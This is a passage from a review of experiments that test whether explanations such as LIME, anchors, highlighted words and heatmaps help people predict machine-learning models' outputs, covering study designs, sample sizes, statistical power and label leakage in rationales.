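The anchor for the original review was a single word, "bittersweet". An anchor is only a sufficient condition for the output, so it puts no limit on the probability of a positive output once the edit removes the word. A student who mistakes it for a necessary condition will conclude that the output must change. That answer is correct for this question, but the same reasoning would give the wrong answer on another review that is positive for several independent reasons.

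LIME's explanation was misleading here. It gave a baseline of 0.91 and listed five words, each with a weight smaller than 0.04 in either direction. The edit replaced three of these words. The baseline and the two remaining weights add up to at least 0.83, so a student who did the arithmetic would confidently predict "positive". But the weights cover only words in the original review. "Devoid" wasn't one of them, so the explanation doesn't show how it affects the classifier's prediction.

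The decision boundary method showed students a version that the classifier labeled negative: "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." This looks more useful, since "teary" is fairly close to "sappy", but Hase and Bansal point out that it is hard to tell whether the two sentences are alike in the ways that affect the classifier's prediction. The prototype was a review praising a director's handling of his screenplay, with no words marked as important, and it is hard to see how students could have used it.

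Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations would separate the conditions that are necessary for an output from those that are merely sufficient, and would show which similarities between inputs matter. They also suspect that single words are the wrong units for explaining a text classifier. The two examples above are only two of many, and the output stayed the same in the one that went well but changed in the one that went badly. A student who assumed that small edits never change the output would have got the first right and the second wrong without any explanation. The balanced edits keep that assumption from helping over the whole test, but it could easily account for a couple of answers to a single question.

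### Odd sentences and limited memory

To make an edited review, Hase and Bansal randomly swapped words for others nearby in a word embedding, which places words that occur in similar contexts close together. They generated 10,000 versions of each review and picked one at random from those that produced the output they needed. For a census record, they changed one to three fields to random values. They acknowledge that the edited reviews, which can contain phrases like "vibrant with devoid events", are regularly unlike anything the classifier would encounter in practice, especially when the edit has to flip the output. They kept these reviews because the classifier still produces an output for them, and they wanted to test all of its possible behaviour.

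That is a fair aim, but someone with a good sense of how the classifier treats real reviews may have no idea what it does with broken ones. However, the word swaps closely resemble the ones Ribeiro and colleagues use to compute anchors, so they should, if anything, have suited that method. Anchors still gained only 1.71 points on film reviews.

The forward test had a different weakness. Students couldn't look back at the 16 examples while making their predictions, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. The test therefore measures how memorable an explanation is as well as how informative, and 16 explanations full of decimal weights are a lot to remember. Hase and Bansal suggest this may be why prototypes gained 9.53 points in the counterfactual test, where each explanation sat beside its question, but lost 2.64 in the forward test. They also let students read at their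 own pace, so every method had the same number of examples but not the same study time. LIME and anchors have procedures for choosing a small set of examples that covers as many cases as possible, but Hase and Bansal did not use them because the other methods have no equivalent. LIME and anchors might have done better in the forward test with well-chosen examples.

Which test is more realistic depends on the work. The counterfactual test is close to the job of a loan officer who can look at the explanation for why the network refused an applicant while she considers what a higher income would change. If she read a batch of explanations in training last month and now has to predict the network's decisions from memory, the forward test is closer to her job, because people taking it can also forget what they read.

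## Which kinds of explanation have helped people predict models?

Hase and Bansal's experiment with 32 students gave only weak evidence that any explanation helps, and the most believable case was LIME on census records. Other researchers have run similar experiments with more people, other data or both, and found gains ranging from zero to more than 30 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from the explanations and the data, but much of it comes from what each team compared the explanations with, so it is risky to compare the scores without checking how each team got them.

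### Rules and weights for records

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who were taking or had taken a machine-learning course. One model predicted income from census records, and another predicted whether someone released from prison would be rearrested. A typical anchor for the second model was that if a person had no earlier convictions, no prison violations and a crime that was not against property, the model predicts no rearrest.

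Each student saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. After each of these three stages, the student predicted the model's output for ten new records, answering only when very confident and otherwise choosing "I don't know". All 26 students made predictions without explanations for both models. Each then used LIME for one model and anchors for the other, so roughly 13 people produced each of the LIME and anchor figures below. Precision is the share of answers given that were correct. The "overall" columns estimate the score on all ten records, assuming as before that students would have got half of the skipped ones right.

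| Explanations seen | Census: precision | Census: answered | Census: overall | Rearrest: precision | Rearrest: answered | Rearrest: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 54% | 83.1% | 63.5% | 71% |
| One LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 66% | 98.1% | 55.4% | 77% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 72% | 97.8% | 24.6% | 62% |
| Two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 81% | 72.9% | 63.1% | 64% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 73% | 95.8% | 45.4% | 71% |

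The students who saw anchors were usually right when they answered, and they were faster. After one explanation, they took 13 seconds per census record, while students who saw LIME took 28.5 seconds. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute these results to anchors making clear where they apply, whereas readers can easily apply LIME's weights too widely. If LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", a reader may expect "not" to count as positive in "not good" too.

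Anchors look much worse in the overall columns. Students who saw two LIME explanations of the census model would have scored about 81%, against 73% for two anchors. For the rearrest model, students would have scored the same with two anchors as with no explanation. These are rough estimates because they assume chance guessing on records people would rather skip, and people may do better than that. Still, the study mainly shows that anchors make people more careful, which is valuable if a wrong prediction does more harm than no prediction. It is weaker evidence that anchors teach people more about the model. Hase and Bansal, who required an answer to every question, found no significant gain from anchors.

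This study, like Hase and Bansal's, had no group that went through every stage without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from practice. But practice can't explain the whole pattern, because precision with LIME on the rearrest model fell from 98.1% to 72.9% after the second explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried anchors and LIME on a system that answers questions about a picture. One anchor raised precision from 61.5% to 93.0% for the first picture and from 68.4% to 98.9% for the second. LIME's figures were 57.5% and 76.3%. In one of their examples of an anchor, the word "What" was enough to make the system answer "dog" to almost any question about a photograph, including "What floor is featured in this picture?" A short rule conveys such a simple flaw very well, but heatmaps may not. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) describes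 an earlier study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which heatmaps on the pictures did not help people predict a system of the same type.

### Highlighted words

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) reports the largest gains in any of these experiments. Workers on a crowdsourcing site read a text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed how a small neural network had classified it. For 445 workers, the texts were film reviews, which the network classified as positive or negative. For 406 workers, they were messages from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism, which the network classified by group.

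Nguyen used several methods to choose the highlighted words. One was LIME. Another deleted each word in turn and measured how much the network's confidence dropped. A third used gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. For comparison, some workers saw random words highlighted.

With random highlights, workers guessed the model's output correctly 52.2% of the time for film reviews and 61.6% for the messages. With the deletion method, they were right 86.8% of the time for film reviews. For the messages, accuracy was highest with gradient highlights, at 79.0%. Accuracy fell as Nguyen replaced more of the ten gradient words with random ones, so the workers were responding to which words were highlighted.

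These gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. The highlights explained the same output that workers had to guess, so they could give the answer away. Nguyen also had no group that read the texts without highlights. The gain of almost 35 points on film reviews is over workers who saw random highlights, which seem to have misled them. Nguyen's figures imply that these workers gave the answer that matched the review's true sentiment only about 56% of the time, and most people who read a film review would surely do better. Workers earned three cents per answer and probably looked at the coloured words instead of reading the text.

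Even so, the highlights often failed. The network wrongly classified one negative film review as positive, partly because it had learned to associate the names "Quentin" and "Clint" with praise. Both names were highlighted, but most workers guessed "negative". They could see which words mattered, but not whether the network counted them as positive or negative.

Arora and colleagues removed the first problem by showing explanations only after people had guessed. Their 173 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, worked with two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so the participants had few useful intuitions about it. The models reached 87.8% and 89.8%. The first was a logistic regression on single words. The second was BERT, a neural network that Google researchers had trained on large amounts of text, which Arora and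 colleagues then trained further on hotel reviews.

For each review, participants guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident, without changing what the reviewer said about the stay. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't add a complaint about an unfriendly waiter. They saw the model's output and confidence update as they typed. In training, highlights showed which words mattered to the model's output, and a test review without highlights followed every two training reviews. Each participant worked through 30 reviews and saw the model's output for about 225 different texts. The editing task is close to the counterfactual task that Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed, in which people must find the change themselves.

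Some participants saw no highlights, and others saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Two more groups saw explanations from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to copy BERT's outputs on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. Its predictions matched BERT's 88.2% of the time. One group saw only highlights based on the linear model's weights, and the other also saw the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

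| What participants saw for BERT in training | Outputs guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped by editing | Average drop in confidence at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the linear copy | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same highlights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

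None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses. This was also true for the logistic regression, where people who saw the model's actual weights for the words in each review guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% without them. Arora and colleagues call this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because participants could also experiment with the model. But their accuracy figure includes guesses people made before seeing any explanation, so it would understate the effect if the explanations helped only towards the end of the session.

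The cue words made a difference when people edited reviews. People who had studied the list flipped the model's prediction on 31.6% of the test reviews, even though they could no longer see the list or the highlights. About one in five of their edits used a cue word. Highlights from the linear copy alone produced only a marginally significant gain at test (p < 0.1). For the logistic regression, seeing the weights increased the average drop in the model's confidence at test from 5.9 to 8.9 points. Arora and colleagues describe this increase as significant at the .05 level in their text, but their results table marks it only at .1.

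People could change BERT's output without being able to predict it. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because someone can learn a few associations without knowing how they all add up. If the loan officer knows that a longer employment history helps, she can improve an application without being able to say whether the bank's network will approve it. LIME's highlights attracted attention but weren't much use. The first word that people replaced was among the top fifth of LIME's highlighted words 67.2% of the time, but these edits reduced BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by the other methods.

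### Heatmaps on images

Image classifiers raise a further difficulty, because highlighting a patch of pixels doesn't name the feature it shows. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Next to each photograph were 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps on these 12 examples, but never on the photograph they were asked about. The heatmaps show each pixel's share of the network's output, calculated by tracing the output back through the network.

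People who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = .045). The gain is small, and the choice of photographs makes both scores look better than they are. For each animal, the network correctly detected it in three photographs, missed it in two and wrongly reported it in another two. The set included no photographs in which the network correctly reported nothing. Someone who always answered "yes, the network will detect it" would have been right on 10 of the 14 photographs (71%), a higher score than either group's.

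Participants mostly went wrong by trusting the network too much. They expected it to be correct on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was correct on only 42.9%. The heatmaps did change what people noticed. When asked what the network was sensitive to, people who had seen them mostly named things like legs, ears or outlines, while the others more often mentioned the background or colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a heatmap can't highlight general properties such as contrast or lighting, so it may draw attention away from them even when they matter.

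Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 Mechanical Turk participants and three sets of images. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, because the researchers had trained it on biased pictures. In the second, a network separated two families of leaves that lay people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a standard network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

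Participants studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new images shown without explanations. They did this three times and could look back at the examples while answering. Each person took part in only one condition, which avoids the practice effects in Hase and Bansal's design. Unlike most other experiments, this one also had a control condition, in which participants saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the network. If people do better simply because a heatmap makes them look harder, these heatmaps should help too.

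Colin and colleagues score each method by dividing people's accuracy with explanations by their accuracy without them. The table instead shows average accuracy over the three rounds, calculated from their results. Each figure comes from about 30 people. An asterisk marks methods that did significantly better than no explanation.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
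| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions of an image, raised people's accuracy by about 21 points for huskies and wolves, which makes sense because anyone who sees the snow highlighted in several pictures can work out the rule. The unrelated heatmaps didn't help, so the effect can't come from extra attention alone. Plain gradient maps were among the worst methods for huskies and wolves but among the best for leaves, which is a good reason not to rank methods on a single dataset. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly with both.

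None of the six heatmap methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues checked whether the heatmaps there were less faithful to the network or more complicated to look at, but neither difference explained the failure. They think heatmaps fail here because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not which features of those parts matter. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, the observer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their width, shape or colour. To test this, they used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. The more alike these regions were, the less the heatmaps helped, and on the foxes they were very similar for all six methods.

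This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from three datasets that differ in many other ways. For example, the husky network had one crude flaw, while the researchers chose the foxes because the network misclassified so many of them. A better test would keep the network and the task fixed and vary only how similar the highlighted regions look.

### Prototypes, concepts and generated images

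Other types of explanation might show what a network detects in an image, even if heatmaps don't. Prototypes show a matching picture, concept methods group regions that the network treats alike, and some methods generate a new version of the image that changes the network's output. The two main studies that compared these types with human participants didn't measure prediction in the usual sense, but their results are still relevant to it.

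*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two heatmap methods and two prototype methods with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, people saw a model's prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, people saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about birds, for instance. People struggled with this task. For example, the paper reports an accuracy of only 40%, where guessing would give 25%.

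In both tasks, people judge whether the model is right, whereas in a simulation test they predict its output. But a loan officer who is convinced by the explanation for a mistaken refusal won't predict the same mistake next time either. Kim and colleagues also found that people and prototype models often differ on which image regions look alike. This makes prototypes hard to use for prediction, because applying one to a new image requires knowing what the model treats as similar.

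These results come from simplified explanations. One of the prototype models compares each image with ten stored patches per bird species and combines the matches using scores and weights, but participants saw only the matches. The other model is a tree with 511 decision points, but participants had to make only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object to this kind of simplification because they think the comparison should account for an explanation's complexity. The full versions would probably have helped people even less.

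In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) compared concept explanations and generated images with a much simpler method. They invented two animals made of blocks, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. In borderline cases, one animal was more often red and the other more often blue, and a neural network trained on the pictures learned to use the colour. The researchers changed one attribute at a time to measure how much each affected the network's output. Moving the legs flipped the output in 41.7% of cases, changing the animal's colour in 7.1%, and changing the background in 2.6%.

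The simple alternative was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, ordered from pictures the network was very certain showed one animal to pictures it was very certain showed the other. The 240 participants each saw either this grid, concept explanations or generated images, and then judged which attributes were relevant to the network. People who saw the grid did better than people who saw concepts. Overall, people did about as well with generated images as with the grid, though they identified some attributes more accurately with generated images.

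Rating attributes is easier than predicting outputs. The experiment may also have been an unfair test of the concepts, since even the five that Sixt and colleagues selected correlated only weakly with the network's output (between 0.21 and 0.34). The grid is still a demanding baseline that other experiments could use. Participants saw 15 training images in Colin and colleagues' study and 12 for each question in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study. When a bank can show the loan officer 50 past decisions, sorted from clear refusals to clear approvals, an explanation is worth her time only if she learns more from it than from those decisions.

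### Where explanations have helped

The table shows the change in the percentage of outputs that people predicted correctly. Unless otherwise noted, the comparison is with people who saw no explanation.

| Study | Explanation | Simulation gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Anchors and LIME, records | Unclear, because people could skip questions | Anchors made people more careful |
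| Hase and Bansal | LIME, census records | +11 points | Probably helped, but very few people |
| Nguyen | Highlighted words, film reviews and messages | Up to +35 and +17 over random highlights | Inflated by the design |
| Arora and colleagues | LIME and integrated gradients for BERT | About −1 | No help |
| Arora and colleagues | Linear copy of BERT, without and with cue words | +3 and −1 | Cue words helped with editing only |
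| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Heatmaps, cats and horses | +6 | Small gain, low accuracy |
| Colin and colleagues | Heatmaps, huskies and wolves | +4 to +21 | Three of six methods clearly helped |
| Colin and colleagues | Heatmaps, leaves | +4 to +10 | Three of six methods clearly helped |
| Colin and colleagues | Heatmaps, foxes | −6 to 0 | No help |
| Kim and colleagues | Heatmaps and prototypes | Not measured | People believed many wrong outputs |
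| Sixt and colleagues | Concepts and generated images | Not measured | No better overall than sorted examples |

Explanations seem to help most when a model relies on a few features that people can recognise and name, such as snow behind a wolf or a handful of fields in a census record. Nguyen's two datasets fit this pattern. In film reviews, deleting the top 6% of words, as ranked by gradients, was enough on average to change the network's output, while in the messages it took 22%, and the highlights helped more on the reviews. People learned little that helped them predict the model when the evidence was spread over many weak cues, as in fake hotel reviews, or when they couldn't tell which detail mattered, as with the foxes.

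The leaf task is a partial exception. Few lay people could name what separates the two families, but heatmaps raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points. People may only need to be able to see the difference once they know where to look. However, participants were already right three times out of four without explanations, so the network's rule can't have been very hard to pick up.

Two results have some support from more than one experiment. The first is that LIME helped people predict models on census records, both in Hase and Bansal's study and, if the estimates for skipped questions are roughly right, in Ribeiro and colleagues'. Both studies were small, however, and used the same income data. The second is that heatmaps helped people discover that the husky network relied on the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin found this in the original LIME paper, where they asked people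 whether they trusted the model, and Colin and colleagues confirmed it by testing prediction directly. Both experiments used a single flaw that the researchers had planted, which is about the easiest thing for an explanation to reveal.

The other findings rest on one study each. Only Arora and colleagues tested cue words from a linear copy, and they didn't try a similar list from another source, so the benefit may come from having any list of words that covers the whole model. The advantage of sorted examples over concepts was tested with only one set of invented animals and one method of finding concepts. Anchors' high precision was measured with 26 students who could decline to answer, and the experiment is worth repeating with a larger group who must answer every question.

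## How many people, which people and how much practice does a test need?

Most of the explanations in these experiments produced no significant gain. They may have taught people nothing, or the experiments may have been too small to detect what people learned. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will give a significant result if there is a real effect of a certain size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) give an example in which 65% of a population prefers one dialogue system to another. A sample of 100 people will reveal this preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will reveal it only about 30% of the time.

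### How many answers, and from how many people

Suppose people predict 65% of the bank network's decisions correctly without explanations and 70% with them. A researcher shows explanations to one group but not to another, and tests the difference at the 5% level. For 80% power, each group must give about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.70, n is about 1,370. If explanations raised accuracy to 75%, about 325 answers per group would be enough.

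But answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person answers m questions and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 32 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 31 × 0.05 = 2.55. We would get a correlation of 0.05 if people's underlying accuracy varied around 65% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

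| Rise in accuracy | Independent answers per group | Answers per group at 32 per person | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% to 70% | 1,370 | 3,500 | 110 |
| 65% to 75% | 325 | 830 | 26 |
| 65% to 80% | 135 | 345 | 11 |

Asking each person more questions helps only up to a point. If the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.05, one person's answers never provide more information than 1/0.05 = 20 independent answers, so detecting a five-point gain takes at least 69 people per group.

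### Testing the same people twice

Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 responses for each method on each dataset, far fewer than this calculation calls for. But their students answered the same questions before and after seeing explanations. This design needs fewer answers because differences between people, and between easy and hard questions, affect both rounds and largely cancel out. Only the questions on which someone changed their answer carry information about the gain.

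If explanations lead people to change 10% of their answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, the gain is five points and the test needs about 470 pairs of answers. It needs about 780 pairs to detect the same gain when those shares are 15% and 10%. Pairing the answers has no advantage if a person's second answer is unrelated to their first. Card and colleagues similarly point out that a comparison of two classifiers on the same test items has more power when the classifiers get the same result on more of the items.

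Even with this advantage, the experiment was too small to reliably detect gains smaller than about 11 to 19 points. Hase and Bansal's 95% intervals extended 8 to 13 points either side of the estimate, and a test has 80% power only for gains at least about 1.4 times the half-width of its interval.

Large studies can have the same problem if they divide people among many conditions. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for their heatmap experiment, but each condition had only about 30, each making 21 predictions. With the same correlation of 0.05, this is enough to detect gains of about ten points. The null results from the hotel-review study are more informative. Arora and colleagues estimated that LIME changed people's accuracy in predicting BERT by between −5.5 and +5.4 points, which rules out, at least for this task, a gain as large as the one Hase and Bansal reported for LIME on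 census records.

Low power also makes significant results less reliable. Card and colleagues point out that significant findings from small experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes get its direction wrong. LIME's estimated gain on census records was 11.25 points, with an interval of ±8.83. If the true gain were five points, an experiment this precise would detect it only about one time in five. The estimate would then be at least 8.8 points, because nothing smaller would be significant. So even if LIME helps with census records, the true gain is probably below 11 points.

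### How large the published studies are

Researchers rarely report these calculations. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies of explanations and found that 194 gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples. More than two thirds of all the papers drew conclusions about "people" or "users" in general, but among the quantitative papers, those with such broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples than the rest.

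*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of older work, reports that most studies had fewer than 100 participants, and that studies with students typically had about 20. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 more recent studies, which had between 3 and 680 participants each. The average was 95, and 81 of the studies had fewer than 100. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 papers, mostly from leading conferences, and reports a higher average of about 350 for experiments in which lay people each saw only one condition. Researchers have to divide those 350 people among all their conditions.

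These reviews cover all kinds of user studies, including many that measured trust or satisfaction, so they don't show how large simulation tests usually are. Still, an experiment with 95 people and three conditions would have about 32 in each. Under the assumptions above, that is enough to detect a ten-point gain but not a five-point one.

Researchers can calculate in advance how many people a test needs. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a survey experiment about explanations of AI decisions, the researchers calculated that they needed 106 people in each of six groups, or 636 in total. Recruiting more than that was sensible, because only 698 of the 839 people they recruited were left for the analysis.

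### Analysing the answers

An analysis has to allow for chance in the choice of questions as well as people. Thirty-two loan applications are a small sample of those a network might process, and an explanation that helps with these 32 might not help with another set. Hase and Bansal therefore redrew both the questions and the students in their bootstrap. They also gave everyone working on a dataset the same questions, which makes methods easier to compare, but they acknowledge that each additional student then adds less information.

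Arora and colleagues used a mixed-effects model instead. They divided participants into five cohorts, and each cohort had its own set of test reviews. The model is

y = β₀ + β_treatment × x_treatment + α_cohort × x_cohort

where y is the outcome, β₀ is the baseline, β_treatment is the effect of an explanation compared with none, and α_cohort allows for a cohort whose reviews happened to be harder or whose members happened to be better at the task. The formula has no term for the individual participant. This is fine if each data point is one participant's average, but if it is a single answer, the intervals are probably too narrow.

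Testing several explanations at once requires more answers per group. A researcher who compares five kinds of explanation with no explanation, and lowers the significance threshold from .05 to .01 to account for the multiple comparisons, needs about 2,040 independent answers per group instead of 1,370 to detect a five-point gain. Choosing one main comparison in advance reduces the number of answers needed. Rong and colleagues recommend publishing the hypotheses, the planned sample size and the rules for excluding data before the study starts, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that worked.

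Regression to the mean is mostly a problem when groups are small. If three people with a true accuracy of 65% each answer 32 questions, their combined score will quite often be 60% or lower by chance. If they then score 65% in the second round, they will appear to have gained at least five points, even if the explanations were useless.

### Practice can help more than explanations

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people learn just from seeing a model's answers. The model was a visual question-answering (VQA) system, which answers a question about a photograph by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each of 280 Mechanical Turk workers saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?", paired with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the system would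 answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

Some workers received feedback after each practice guess, but none received any during the test. Without feedback, workers correctly predicted whether the system would answer correctly 62.66% of the time, compared with 58.29% for someone who always said it would. Feedback raised accuracy by 13.09 points. When workers had to predict the system's exact answer, feedback raised accuracy from 21.27% to 51.11%. Someone who always gave the system's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.43%, so workers who received feedback must have learned more than the most common answers. For example, they learned that the system usually answers "What time is it?" with something like "daytime" instead of a time on the clock.

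The researchers also tried three kinds of explanation. One was a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, without naming them. Another showed which parts of the photograph and which words of the question the system weighted most, and the third was a Grad-CAM heatmap. None of them made a significant difference, whether or not workers also received feedback. Workers who received feedback may already have learned most of what they could from 50 examples, but that would not explain the result for those who received none.

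The study behind this null result could easily have missed a gain of a few points, because its 280 workers were spread over two tasks and many combinations of feedback and explanation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also support their conclusion by noting that the groups' confidence intervals overlap, but two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant. The effect of feedback is much more certain because it was so large. However, it depended on favourable conditions, since each worker practised 50 times on the same question used in the test. A loan officer who sees 50 varied applications would probably learn more slowly.

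Because practice alone can produce gains this large, a test needs a baseline in which people see examples without explanations, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Explanations can also suggest patterns that aren't there. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations when they tried their own tasks.

### Order, fatigue and memory

Practice also limits how researchers can reuse participants. Chandrasekaran and colleagues allowed each worker to do only one task, because what people learned about the system would have carried over to the next task. This made data collection slow. Predicting exact answers took about 24 minutes on average, which is long for Mechanical Turk, so the participants were people willing to do long tasks.

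When each person sees several kinds of explanation, Rong and colleagues recommend randomising the order. Some researchers use a Latin square, a schedule in which each condition appears equally often in each position. This spreads the effects of fatigue and practice evenly across the conditions, but people still know something about the model by the time they reach the later ones. If they learn a lot from whichever explanation they see first, the others will look less useful than they are.

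Hase and Bansal's students had to remember everything until the end. Arora and colleagues avoided this by alternating between training and test reviews. Explanations still didn't clearly improve people's predictions, so forgetting is unlikely to be the only reason for the null results. But Arora and colleagues' sessions lasted 90 minutes, and some participants may have been tired by the end.

### Students, crowd workers and experts

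Hase and Bansal chose students with some technical training because the explanations involved conditional probabilities and other quantitative ideas. That makes the test fairer, but the results may not apply to people without this training. Rong and colleagues say, for example, that a study of loan-decision explanations meant for bank customers shouldn't include only computer science students, who may already know how such explanations work.

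Crowd workers are not necessarily lay people. Of the 152 papers that Peters and Carman classed as studies of lay users only, 107 gave no sign that the researchers had checked whether participants had a technical background. A few programmers in a small group could noticeably raise its score.

Crowdsourcing studies also have to deal with careless answers. Arora and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%. They gave these workers a trial with two reviews and rejected anyone who guessed the model's output within five seconds, which is too fast to have read the review. Those who passed received $20 for the main study, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each prediction they flipped. Chandrasekaran and colleagues paid an average of $3 plus a performance bonus of 44 cents. Bonuses encourage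 effort, and attention checks during a long survey can catch people who have stopped reading. But with strict screening, the results describe careful, motivated people, whom an explanation may help more than it would help a busy loan officer.

Experts are the hardest group to recruit. In Rong and colleagues' survey, one medical study had 14 professionals and another had five radiologists, and a review they cite found that most studies of expertise had between five and ten experts. By the earlier calculation, comparing two groups of ten experts, with 32 questions per expert, would reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Testing each expert with and without explanations would help, but the researcher would then have to control for practice.

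Results from lay people may not hold for experts. Rong and colleagues describe one study in which explanations improved novices' performance but made experts worse, and another in which novices and experts benefited from different kinds of explanation. Both studies measured how well people did a task with a model's help, not how well they predicted the model. Studies that give experts and lay people the same simulation test are hard to find. An expert may start with a higher score because she knows the subject, which leaves less room for explanations to improve it, or she may find it harder to predict a model that reaches its answers differently than she would.

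These requirements make a well-designed test expensive. At Arora and colleagues' base rate of $20 per person, a study with five kinds of explanation, a control group and 110 people in each group would cost $13,200 before bonuses, and hiring professionals would cost far more. The cost is one reason researchers have tried to replace the human observer with a model.

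## What if the explanation gives the answer away?

An experiment can measure the wrong thing if its explanations contain the answers. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward test by testing people on different inputs from the ones explained. That is harder with free-text rationales, because a rationale usually concerns a single case. A sentence about why marathon runners collapse won't help anyone predict what a model says about storing mushrooms. So researchers have often shown observers a rationale next to the input it explains and asked them to predict the model's output.

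Label leakage means that an explanation gives away the output itself. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who reads this can pick "exhaustion" without reading the question. But the same words also give a reason of sorts, since they connect exhaustion with running too hard.

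An explanation can also give the answer away without stating it. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, point out that explanations of the form "A is a B" tend to accompany entailment, and "A is not a B" contradiction. A reader can therefore often guess the output from the explanation's grammar.

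Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations leak the answer in about 85% of cases in CoS-E, a dataset of multiple-choice common-sense questions, and about 97% in e-SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Discarding every item that leaks would leave very little to test. It would also remove good explanations, since someone who explains an answer well will normally mention it. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, and some researchers count it as a merit. *WeNLEX* (2026), which evaluates explanations of a chest X-ray classifier, measures, among other things, how often a second model can recover the classifier's label from the explanation alone.

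### Adjusting the score

Hase and colleagues address leakage with a score called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). They replace the human observer with a simulator, a 220-million-parameter version of the language model T5, which they train to predict the task model's outputs. During training they randomly hide either the input or the explanation, so the simulator can later make predictions from both or from either one alone.

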